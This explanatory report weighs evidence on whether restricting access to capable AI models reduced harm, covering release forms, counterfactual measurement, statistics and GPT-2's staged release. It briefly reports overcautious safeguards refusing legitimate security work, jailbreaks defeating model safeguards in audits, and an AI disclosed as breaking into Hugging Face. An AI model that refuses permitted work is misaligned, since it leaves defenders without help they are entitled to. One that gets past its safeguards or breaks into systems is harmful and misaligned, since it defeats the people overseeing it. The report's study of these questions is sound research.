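# Have restrictions on access to capable AI models made people safer? The evidence

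## What has been restricted, and how it was meant to reduce harm

Access restrictions on AI models are limits that a developer, or occasionally a government, places on who may use a model and for what. They became a public issue in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text. Since then developers have withheld some models, released others in stages, given only selected organisations access, or sold access with certain uses blocked. The usual reason has been safety. A model that writes fluent prose can write propaganda, and a model that finds flaws in software can help intruders as well as the people who maintain the software. Many safety researchers have pressed for restrictions on these grounds. Even if their concerns are correct, it takes evidence to show whether the restrictions made anyone safer.

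There seem to be many output measures and few outcome measures. An output measure counts what a programme did, such as bugs found, accounts banned or hours of testing. An outcome measure counts harm in the world, such as successful attacks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This output measure may be excellent news, but nobody can tell from it how many of those issues an intruder would have found, or how many break-ins the repairs prevented.

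### Five forms of restriction

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems on a scale with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. This section uses a slightly different division, which is more useful for a question about harm. The categories below overlap, and one model can pass through several of them.

- Withholding a model: the developer builds it and gives the public no access. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
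- Staged release: the developer makes a model available in steps, by size of model or by group of users, and watches for problems between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months, a process that Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described from the inside.
- Partner-only access: chosen organisations get the model and the public does not. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations received Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for defensive work.
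- Public release with safeguards: anyone may use the model, but the developer adds measures that refuse, block, reroute or monitor dangerous requests. Claude Fable 5 came out with safeguards against hacking tasks that many users thought too broad, as the company acknowledged in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- Government review or suspension: a state examines a model before release, or orders it withdrawn. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer; access began to return on 1 July, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

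Delaying a model's training does not restrict access, because there is no model yet to withhold. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It had separately paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. That pause is an access restriction. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) did not distinguish it from the training delay, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported the two separately.

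All five forms depend on the developer keeping the model's trained parameters private. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose parameters people can download. After that, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see what people do with it, and users can remove its content filters. A leak has the same effect as publishing the parameters. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, and someone leaked the parameters 12 days later, as Solaiman recounted.

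In August 2019 OpenAI expected staged release, combined with sharing among partners, to become a foundation of responsible publication. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, most companies instead settled on testing a model, adding safety measures and then releasing it, until Anthropic returned to withholding with Mythos Preview in 2026. Large companies did become more closed. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that openness was the norm until GPT-2, and that the number of systems developers built and kept closed rose sharply after 2021. That trend is weak evidence of caution, because a company may also keep a model closed to protect its intellectual property.

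### Who decides

Developers mostly decide for themselves how to release their models and who gets access. Solaiman observed in 2023 that no standards body existed to settle what counts as a responsible release, and that has changed less than the amount of political argument suggests. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess powerful models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory approval (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). An official has since called the framework final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order also gives federal agencies a role in choosing which "trusted partners" receive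 a model early, but sets no criteria for the choice (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The Fable 5 directive shows that a government can also compel developers to act.

Safety researchers have shaped these decisions from inside and outside AI companies. Jack Clark, who made the public case for GPT-2's staged release as OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress in June 2019 that the staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. He later co-founded Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop "if-then commitments" in 2023 and privately encouraged developers to adopt them. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives their general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development until they are. By September 2024, Google DeepMind,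 OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans for one.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a stricter tier of protections, including defences against theft of the model's parameters and against universal jailbreaks, which are methods of broadly bypassing a model's safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) treated such steps as an admission that the risks were real, and as a reason why private companies should not decide alone what is safe enough. Some company leaders now say they agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposed legislation that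 would include compulsory testing. For now, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complained, Anthropic decides for itself when its own delay has served its purpose.

Researchers have never all supported restriction. The day after the GPT-2 announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. They argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. An outside contributor to The Gradient defended the company in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that developers have to consider how people might misuse what they publish. The engineer Chip Huyen thought that the staged release did little, because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

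Later critics raised other objections. Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report while at OpenAI, warned in 2023 that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies and leaves outsiders unable to examine the systems properly. By contrast, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standard of caution "woefully inadequate" and doubts that voluntary testing has any force. So "the restrictions did not work" can mean four things, each requiring different evidence: that the model was harmless, that attackers had substitutes, that outsiders who might have spotted problems lacked access, or that the restrictions were too weak.

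### Timeline, February 2019 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only a much smaller version | OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) |
| May 2019 | OpenAI releases the second-smallest of the four versions | Solaiman and colleagues |
| August 2019 | OpenAI releases the second-largest version | Solaiman and colleagues |
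| November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full model | Solaiman and colleagues |
| 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through its own servers and not as a download | Solaiman |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion's parameters leak 12 days after its hosted release | Solaiman |
| 2023 | Karnofsky and others develop if-then commitments | Carnegie Endowment |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with a stricter tier of protections | Newman and colleagues |
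| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Mondaq |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs the order on voluntary government review | Cameron |
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic widens Mythos access from roughly 50 to 200 organisations | Mondaq |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US directive | Anthropic |
| 1 July 2026 | Access to Fable 5 begins to return | Stanciuc |
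| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its AI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | KTVU |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | KTVU |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces that it is delaying the training of its next model | ABC News |

### Four routes from restriction to less harm

Restricting access to a model most directly reduces harm by keeping attackers from using it. This works only if the model would give an attacker uplift, meaning that people do the task better with the model than without it. Karnofsky's example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If the novice would get equally far with a search engine, withholding the model does not prevent the harm. The attacker must also lack a substitute, such as a rival company's model or an open-weight one. Solaiman and colleagues conceded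 in 2019 that because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, motivated actors could replicate the results whether or not the company published the rest.

Controlled tests can show whether a model helps attackers, but attacks prevented by a restriction leave no direct record. There might be indirect evidence, such as attackers complaining that they cannot get the model or using weaker tools instead. Stronger evidence would be a drop in attacks where a restriction applied, with no change in similar places where it did not.

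A head start, unlike denial, assumes that attackers will eventually get the capability. Defenders use the restricted model first to find and report flaws, so that maintainers can write fixes and the owners of affected machines can install them before attackers have an equally good tool. Each step leaves dated records, which makes a head start much easier to study than denial. But counting only the flaws found or fixed can overstate the benefit. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix, and installed fixes reduce harm only if attackers would otherwise have used some of those flaws.

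The length of the head start matters as much as the number of flaws. Amodei estimated, according to ABC News, that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are a chief executive's rough figures for general capability, and the gap in hacking skill could be wider or narrower. If they are about right, defenders have months before attackers catch up, and an organisation that takes a year to update its machines may still be exposed by then.

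Restriction can also give developers time to build safeguards, so that the public later gets a better-protected model. The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to refine its protections on a less dangerous Claude model before making models of Mythos's class widely available. Amodei made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used the time to improve alignment, which means making models behave as people intend.

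The natural test is to run the same attacks against the safeguards from before and after the delay, which a developer can do fairly cheaply. A better score would show that the safeguards improved, but not that the delay was necessary, since engineers can also strengthen safeguards while a model is already being sold.

The last route is detection. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users ask and cut off those who misuse it, which is why Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Detection produces the most records of any route. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* describes a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026 on people who had used Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Such records show that misuse occurred and was detected. They are poor evidence about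 trends, because a rise in banned accounts could mean more misuse or better detection, and a banned user may move to an open-weight model. The most capable attackers may not appear in the records at all. When Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2, they found people discussing it but no direct misuse, and they cautioned that state-level groups are much harder to observe.

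A company that withholds a model completely also has no outside misuse of it to detect or report. One that sells a model widely and monitors it well may report a great deal of misuse, so the number of reported cases is not a reliable way to judge which policy prevented more harm.

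## Why the harm prevented is hard to measure

The benefit of restricting a model is the difference between the number of attacks that follow and the number that would have followed if the developer had released it freely. Researchers can't observe the second number, which is called the counterfactual. They have to estimate it from something they can observe, such as an earlier period, another country or a similar product, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the comparison differs in some way other than the restriction.

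Researchers in medicine and economics face the same problem and often handle it by comparing people who got a treatment with a group that did not. Such groups are unusually hard to find for AI restrictions.

### The net benefit of a restriction

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, supply most of the pieces. They asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. On the attackers' side, it matters whether they would get the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls "counterfactual possession", and whether they could put it to use. On the defenders' side, it also matters whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Applied to restrictions, this gives:

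*Net benefit = harm avoided by denial + lasting gains from the head start − harm from slower defence*

- Harm avoided by denial covers only people who would have misused the model and who actually cannot get it, and only until they find an adequate substitute. It is roughly N × T × a × h, where N is the number of such people, T the months until a substitute arrives, a the extra successful attacks each would carry out per month with the model, and h the average harm per attack.
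- Lasting gains from the head start are attacks that fail later because defenders fixed something before attackers had equal capability. Flaws that defenders would have fixed by then anyway do not count.
- Harm from slower defence comes from attacks that succeed because defenders outside the programme lacked the model, or because its safeguards refused their requests.

Suppose a restriction shuts out 100 attackers for four months. With access, each would have carried out one extra attack every ten months, causing $50,000 of harm per attack. The restriction then prevents $2 million of harm. These numbers are invented, and an error of a factor of two in each of the four inputs could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 16.

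Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the expression leaves out the ordinary commercial and scientific value of using a model, so a positive result would not be enough to justify a restriction. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. These are also the people a restriction can stop, so N may be much smaller than the number of people with bad intentions.

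Nobody seems to have measured any of the three terms in full. The best evidence on N concerns ordinary users. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied scientists' use of ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it, including China and Russia. They trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to scientific preprints. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries. Use was also higher in restricted countries when the comparison covered only Asian countries where English is not an official language, which makes it less likely that the difference only reflects a greater need for help with English. Vocabulary is indirect evidence, and the study covered scientists rather than attackers. But criminals have at least as much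 reason to find a workaround, so counting everyone a restriction formally excludes will overstate N.

Researchers have measured parts of the rest. They have estimated how long rival models take to catch up on benchmarks, which bears on T, and run trials of how much models help people with dangerous tasks, which bears on a. Neither kind of study observes real attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports to estimate h and the level of harm without AI, and has experts review the estimates. This approach seems workable for common crimes but much less so for events with few precedents.

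The head start that early access gives defenders has so far been measured only by output, not by harm prevented, and its value depends heavily on the type of threat. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a software patch in weeks and distribute it automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Some viruses have no vaccine. Early access does little for defenders who have no practical fix.

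Researchers have done the least to measure how much restrictions slow down defenders. Scale Labs, part of the AI company Scale, tested how often models refuse legitimate security work and warned that "real defenders quietly work around the tools" meant to help them. Refusal rates don't measure the resulting harm. To show that harm, someone would have to trace a successful break-in to a request that a model refused.

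The most complete attempt to quantify the effect of denying access is hypothetical. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from novice attackers low. The developer estimates the harm novices would cause without the AI assistant and with an assistant that answers every request. To adjust the second estimate for safeguards, it pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how many hours they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Those hours, plus extra time for each account the developer would have banned, make an attack take longer, and some novices give up.

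This risk model calculates the risk that remains, which is the risk with safeguards minus the risk without the assistant. The risk the safeguards prevented would be the risk from an assistant that answers everything minus the risk with safeguards. Both calculations use measurements of the red team's hours and the AI model's abilities, but the number of people willing to spend months on such an attack has to come largely from expert judgement.

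### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, where the usual claim is that release adds danger. The claim that restriction removed danger is the same claim in reverse, so it needs the same evidence.

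1. Identify the threat: the type of misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. "The restriction made people safer" is too vague to test, while "criminal groups broke into fewer hospitals" is not.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without the model.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Show the marginal risk. Someone claiming a benefit has to show that attackers would have done more harm with the restricted model than they did with whatever they used instead.
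5. Consider how easily defenders could have adapted. If email filters would soon have caught the extra phishing messages, the restriction deserves little credit for stopping them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models increased the risk. In AI Snake Oil's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers, they described one MIT study as a cautionary tale because it did not compare open models with closed models or web search. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

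The paper also works through two cases. It found that open image models posed considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but users could now adapt a model to depict a specific person and run it on a phone. The paper rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with open models. Such estimates can go out of date quickly. This one dates from February 2024, two years before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws.

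Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework does not consider the opportunity cost of not releasing a model, so it captures the effect of denying attackers access much better than the effect of slowing defenders. They also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. The right comparison for an open release is a restricted release as it works in practice, including the users who get past its safeguards.

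The hardest choice is which baseline to compare against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of, say, 2023-level technology with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and attackers need only one. If either company releases its model, the other prevents nothing by restricting its own, but if both restrict, they prevent all of the added harm. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own restriction would be useless if the other releases, and if both act on that reasoning, both will release.

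Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers' safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models, and that some let the company weaken its protections if a rival had released a similar model with fewer protections. They doubt that companies can judge a rival's model or protections well enough to do this. They also list conditions under which total risk would rise anyway, for instance if risk grows with the number of users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with every other available model, because some widely available models already lack sufficient safeguards.

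An estimate of what one past restriction achieved has to account for substitutes, however irresponsibly they were released. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to publish, but it does not help with measuring a past restriction's effect.

### What gets in the way

Substitutes also undermine the most obvious research design, comparing people under a restriction with similar people outside it, because those under it may use another model or find a way to reach the restricted one. Effects spread between the two groups too. When a partner organisation with access to the model fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the new version benefits, including organisations that never had access. An attacker in a country with access can also break into computers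 in a country without it.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how quickly it can become hard to compare people with and without access, because some may look for ways around a ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data on other countries to build a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose after the ban began. So did the use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, from the first working day. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that the ban's estimated effects on output seemed to be fading by the end of its sample, which covered only one working week after the ban began.

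A third analysis of restricted access, *Beyond Code* (2025), explains that the "banned" group includes people who kept access to ChatGPT, so the average effect looks smaller than the effect on those who lost it. *Beyond Code* limits its analysis to the first week to reduce this problem. The smaller number understates what ChatGPT does for people, but it is a fair estimate of what the ban did, since the ban didn't stop everyone from using ChatGPT.

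The effect of any one restriction is also hard to isolate because too many things change at once. The US order on voluntary model review, the expansion of the Mythos programme and the Fable 5 shutdown all came within the first two weeks of June 2026. If attacks had fallen that summer, any of these could have been the reason, as could a police operation or a new release of a popular operating system. Models also reach the public through other companies' products. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) calls them "intermediary assets" for this reason, and warns that their effects are harder to trace than those of a system with one defined purpose.

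The same confusion can arise within a single product. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined safeguards that an outside developer adds to a biology assistant on top of the model provider's own. Two configurations using Anthropic's Opus appeared to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones well. When the researchers separated the effects of the two layers, they found that the provider's protections accounted for the result, and that the added safeguards had changed it by −4.3 points in one configuration and 0.0 in the other. Without that step, a reader might well have credited the added safeguards. The researchers conclude that their evidence does not show a reduction in biological risk.

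Misuse is detected only where someone monitors for it. If a restriction pushes 50 attackers from a monitored service to a downloaded model, the service's count of malicious users falls by 50 and the restriction appears to have worked, even if the attackers do just as much damage as before.

Developers hold most of the data an outside evaluator would want, such as usage logs, the dates on which each restriction took effect and a list of who had access. They have legitimate reasons to keep some of it private, including security and customers' confidentiality. But they also have a stake in the result, and they choose what to publish. Even their release decisions can be hard to reconstruct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised one company's written procedure for these decisions, but called for more detail on who makes them and when.

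### How much a quiet half-year proves

Even a perfect record of serious incidents would leave researchers with too little evidence, because such incidents are rare.

Suppose we expect two serious incidents in six months without a restriction and one with it. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e raised to minus the expected number. That is e⁻², or about 14%, without the restriction, and e⁻¹, or about 37%, with it. Six months without an incident are therefore only about 2.7 times as likely if the restriction works. They should raise the confidence of someone who began at even odds from 50% to about 73% that it works, which is a meaningful increase but far from proof.

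A run of quiet periods is stronger evidence, because the factors multiply:

| Quiet half-years in a row | Chance if the restriction does nothing | Chance if it halves incidents | Factor in favour of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 14% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 5% | 20 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 148 |

Three half-years without an incident would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the restriction, which many people would accept as fairly firm evidence. But a restriction that halves incidents still leaves an average of one per half-year, so it would produce such a run only 5% of the time. In practice there will be incidents, and each one weakens the case. A half-year with one incident favours the restriction by a factor of just 1.4, and a half-year with two points slightly the other way, even though the restriction may be working as intended.

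A more realistic study would add up incidents over about five years, which would give it about an 80% chance of detecting the halving, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Five years is enough only if researchers already know that the unrestricted rate is two incidents per half-year. If they have to estimate that rate from an unrestricted period of equal length, they need about nine years with restrictions and nine without. No model stays at the frontier for nearly that long. Real incidents also tend to come in clusters, since one criminal group may attack many victims, and this makes the required period longer still.

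Waiting longer also cannot show whether the restriction reduced a real danger or the model was never dangerous. If the model was never dangerous, and an average of one incident per half-year would have occurred with or without the restriction, the chance of a half-year with no incidents is 37%. The chance is the same if the restriction halved a real danger from two incidents per half-year to one, so even a hundred quiet half-years would not favor either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers need separate evidence about how much the model would have added to the danger.

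Catastrophes are too rare for a few years without one to show that restrictions work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. If these estimates are right, a year without such an epidemic is less than 1% more likely with the safeguards than without them, and it would take about 350 such years in a row for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. The forecasts are a useful summary of what experts believe, but they don't measure the safeguards' actual effect or separate the benefit of restricting models from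 that of screening DNA orders.

### Designs that could do better

Assigning access at random is the most convincing way to measure the effect, at least for defenders. When more organisations qualify for a partner-only programme than it can take, the developer could choose by lottery who enters first, then compare break-ins among early and late entrants. Without a lottery, partners are likely to differ from other organisations in the size of their security teams and in many other ways.

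*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) illustrates how much such selection can matter. Windows gave a new feature to a random group of users and let others choose whether to adopt it. Simple comparisons differed from the experiment's result by a meaningful margin. More careful statistical methods could recover that result, but without a preliminary step, they could be as biased as the simple comparisons.

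A lottery gives a sound comparison only if one group's access does not also protect the other, which is doubtful when both run the same software. It also needs many participants. If one organisation in ten would suffer a serious break-in during the study without access, and access halved that rate, a standard trial would need roughly 430 organisations in each group, more than twice the number in the whole Mythos programme after its expansion. A lottery among defenders can show how much a head start helps those who get it and how much delay harms the rest. It cannot measure the effect of denying the model to attackers, because that would require giving a dangerous model to a randomly chosen group of criminals.

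Trial results may also stop applying when a model is updated, and researchers cannot usually run a new randomised trial for every update. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses a trial of an old model to bound the effect of a new one, assuming that outcomes are no worse where the new model is right and the old one was wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that advises doctors, but much less so where a more accurate model might help an attacker.

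Phased access is easier to arrange than a lottery. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied Change.org, a petition website that introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. The main analysis, registered in advance, used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the three countries with the tool over the same time. The median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%. Independent raters thought the writing better and more persuasive, so the tool would have looked successful to a company that measured only the quality of the text. Yet the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3.

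This design assumes that trends in the countries would have stayed parallel without the tool, which Corpus and colleagues checked against 65 weeks of earlier data. It also assumes that nothing else affected only one side. A developer could introduce a new safeguard country by country in the same way, but attackers who can change their apparent location would undermine the comparison. Sample size would also be a problem, because serious attacks are far rarer than comments on petitions. The petition estimate was uncertain by almost four points either way, even though the eleven weeks produced 42,111 petitions and about a third of petitions ever get a comment.

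Where no comparison group exists, developers and their critics could at least agree to write down, before a release, how many incidents of a defined type they expect with the restriction and how many without it, so that neither could later claim that any result had proved them right. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, shows why this commitment is useful. They asked forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI models would complete all three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists forecast 40%, which was further off than the 16% forecast by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

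That exercise worked because the trial eventually measured results for both groups, with and without AI. After a real release, we can check only the forecast for the policy the developer chose. Using this method therefore means assuming that people who accurately predict the results of that policy are also reliable about what would have happened under the other one.

Comparing similar products is easier, and outsiders can do much of it. The *Online Harms AI Audit* put the same request to four chatbots in May and June 2026. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation and ChatGPT was somewhere in between. Across longer conversations, about one attack in three succeeded. If researchers could link real cases of harm to each product, they could check whether the stricter ones had fewer cases per user. They would have to assume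 that the products attract similar people, which is probably false because anyone planning harm has a reason to choose the most permissive one. A strict product could then be linked to no harm while the total amount of harm stayed the same.

Shared incident data would improve all of these designs. The records would need common definitions, dates, the model involved if known, and some measure of how many people were using that model. They could also help estimate how many incidents went unrecorded. If two organisations detect incidents independently, each records 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the true total is about 80, because each organisation caught half of the incidents on the other's list. But both may well miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, in which case 80 is too low.

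## The GPT-2 staged release and the releases that followed it

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time between February and November 2019. The episode is unusually easy to study because the restriction had a clear start and end, other people built copies of the model during the restriction, and OpenAI investigated the risks throughout and published the results in the report by Solaiman and colleagues. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, provides an account from outside the company, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff and several of the people who copied GPT-2.

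### What OpenAI was worried about

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fairly fluent news story featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI feared that people would use this ability to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media.

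A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that people had urged him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. By that winter he was generating fake stories about Brexit that alarmed his colleagues. In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles as one of the exciting applications of a related design. OpenAI expected Google to publish its work in the usual way and wanted to raise the issue first.

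The same employee called the decision partly symbolic. OpenAI expected far more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding some of them back. Whether the staged release prevented any harm from GPT-2 is therefore a separate question from whether it changed how developers treated later models.

In February, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not announce the whole plan. It began to call the process "staged release" only in May.

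| Size of model (parameters) | OpenAI's release | Mean credibility of its news stories (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | not tested |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI and its partners tested between releases

OpenAI gave four university groups access to larger models before the public had them. Cornell studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, Oregon studied bias, and Texas at Austin studied detection. The standard agreement required each partner to report every four weeks and to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher.

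The credibility scores in the table come from the Cornell work, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article, and the researchers picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as the real article. But someone running a large disinformation campaign would not have time to pick the best few stories out of every 20 or so.

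In the follow-up study, people no longer selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The mean score rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models, but by only 0.19 between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models, which was not statistically significant. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it continued to withhold the largest one, which was barely better at producing fake news on this measure.

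Many respondents noticed errors but still rated a story as credible because it seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none indicated that a machine had written it. The results are worrying, but the study measured what people thought of a single story in a survey. It did not test whether the stories changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

OpenAI did much of the detection research itself. In May it published a simple classifier based on which words and word pairs appeared in a text. People had written half the test texts and GPT-2 the other half, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier got 88% of texts right when the machine-written half came from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% when it came from the largest. These scores rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, because this makes the prose more predictable.

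By November OpenAI had a stronger detector, which it made by training another language model, RoBERTa, to recognise GPT-2's output. It identified text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. But people wrote most of the text online in 2019, so even a small error rate would affect many human posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2 and the detector made errors at the same 5% rate on both kinds, it would catch 95 of the GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones. A platform that deleted everything flagged would mostly be deleting people's own writing. Accuracy was lower on short posts, passing 90% only at around 70 words.

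An attacker can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a narrower set of texts. One of OpenAI's simpler detectors scored 83% to 85% on ordinary output but 76% on output from a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

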